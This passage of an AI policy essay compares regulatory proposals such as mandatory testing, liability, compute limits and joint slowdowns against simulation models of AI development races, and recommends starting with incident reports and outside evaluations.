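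Mandatory testing also works well in several models, provided it covers both developers and the companies that adapt their systems, and both internal use and public release. Race models support a rule that binds every firm, and in the backfiring model, standards for both the developer and the company adapting its system can make the final product safer. However, testing rules depend on someone knowing what to test for.

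Each of the other proposals depends more heavily on a single assumption. Raising penalties without imposing them sooner helps only if restraint removes a fraction of the pressure. Reducing the number of developers lowers risk if the money behind those that leave doesn't move to those that remain. Limits on computing power depend on chips staying hard to replace with better methods. Liability deters a company that expects to survive the accident and be caught. A joint slowdown can hold if inspectors find cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

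Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence if the people who built them share the same beliefs, and many people who model AI races already worry about those races. Earlier action helps in most simulations partly because the simulations rarely include false alarms. Real monitors will raise many false alarms, and a regulator who has halted harmless AI systems several times will find it harder to halt a dangerous one.

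A government could start by requiring incident reports and outside evaluations, since both can begin within months and neither stops anyone from building AI. The reports would show how long developers take to notice and fix a problem, and the evaluators could record how much testing time changes after a rival's release. After a year or two, modelers could use these records to estimate the strength of the rivalry loop and the delay before restraints take effect, instead of inventing both values as they do now.
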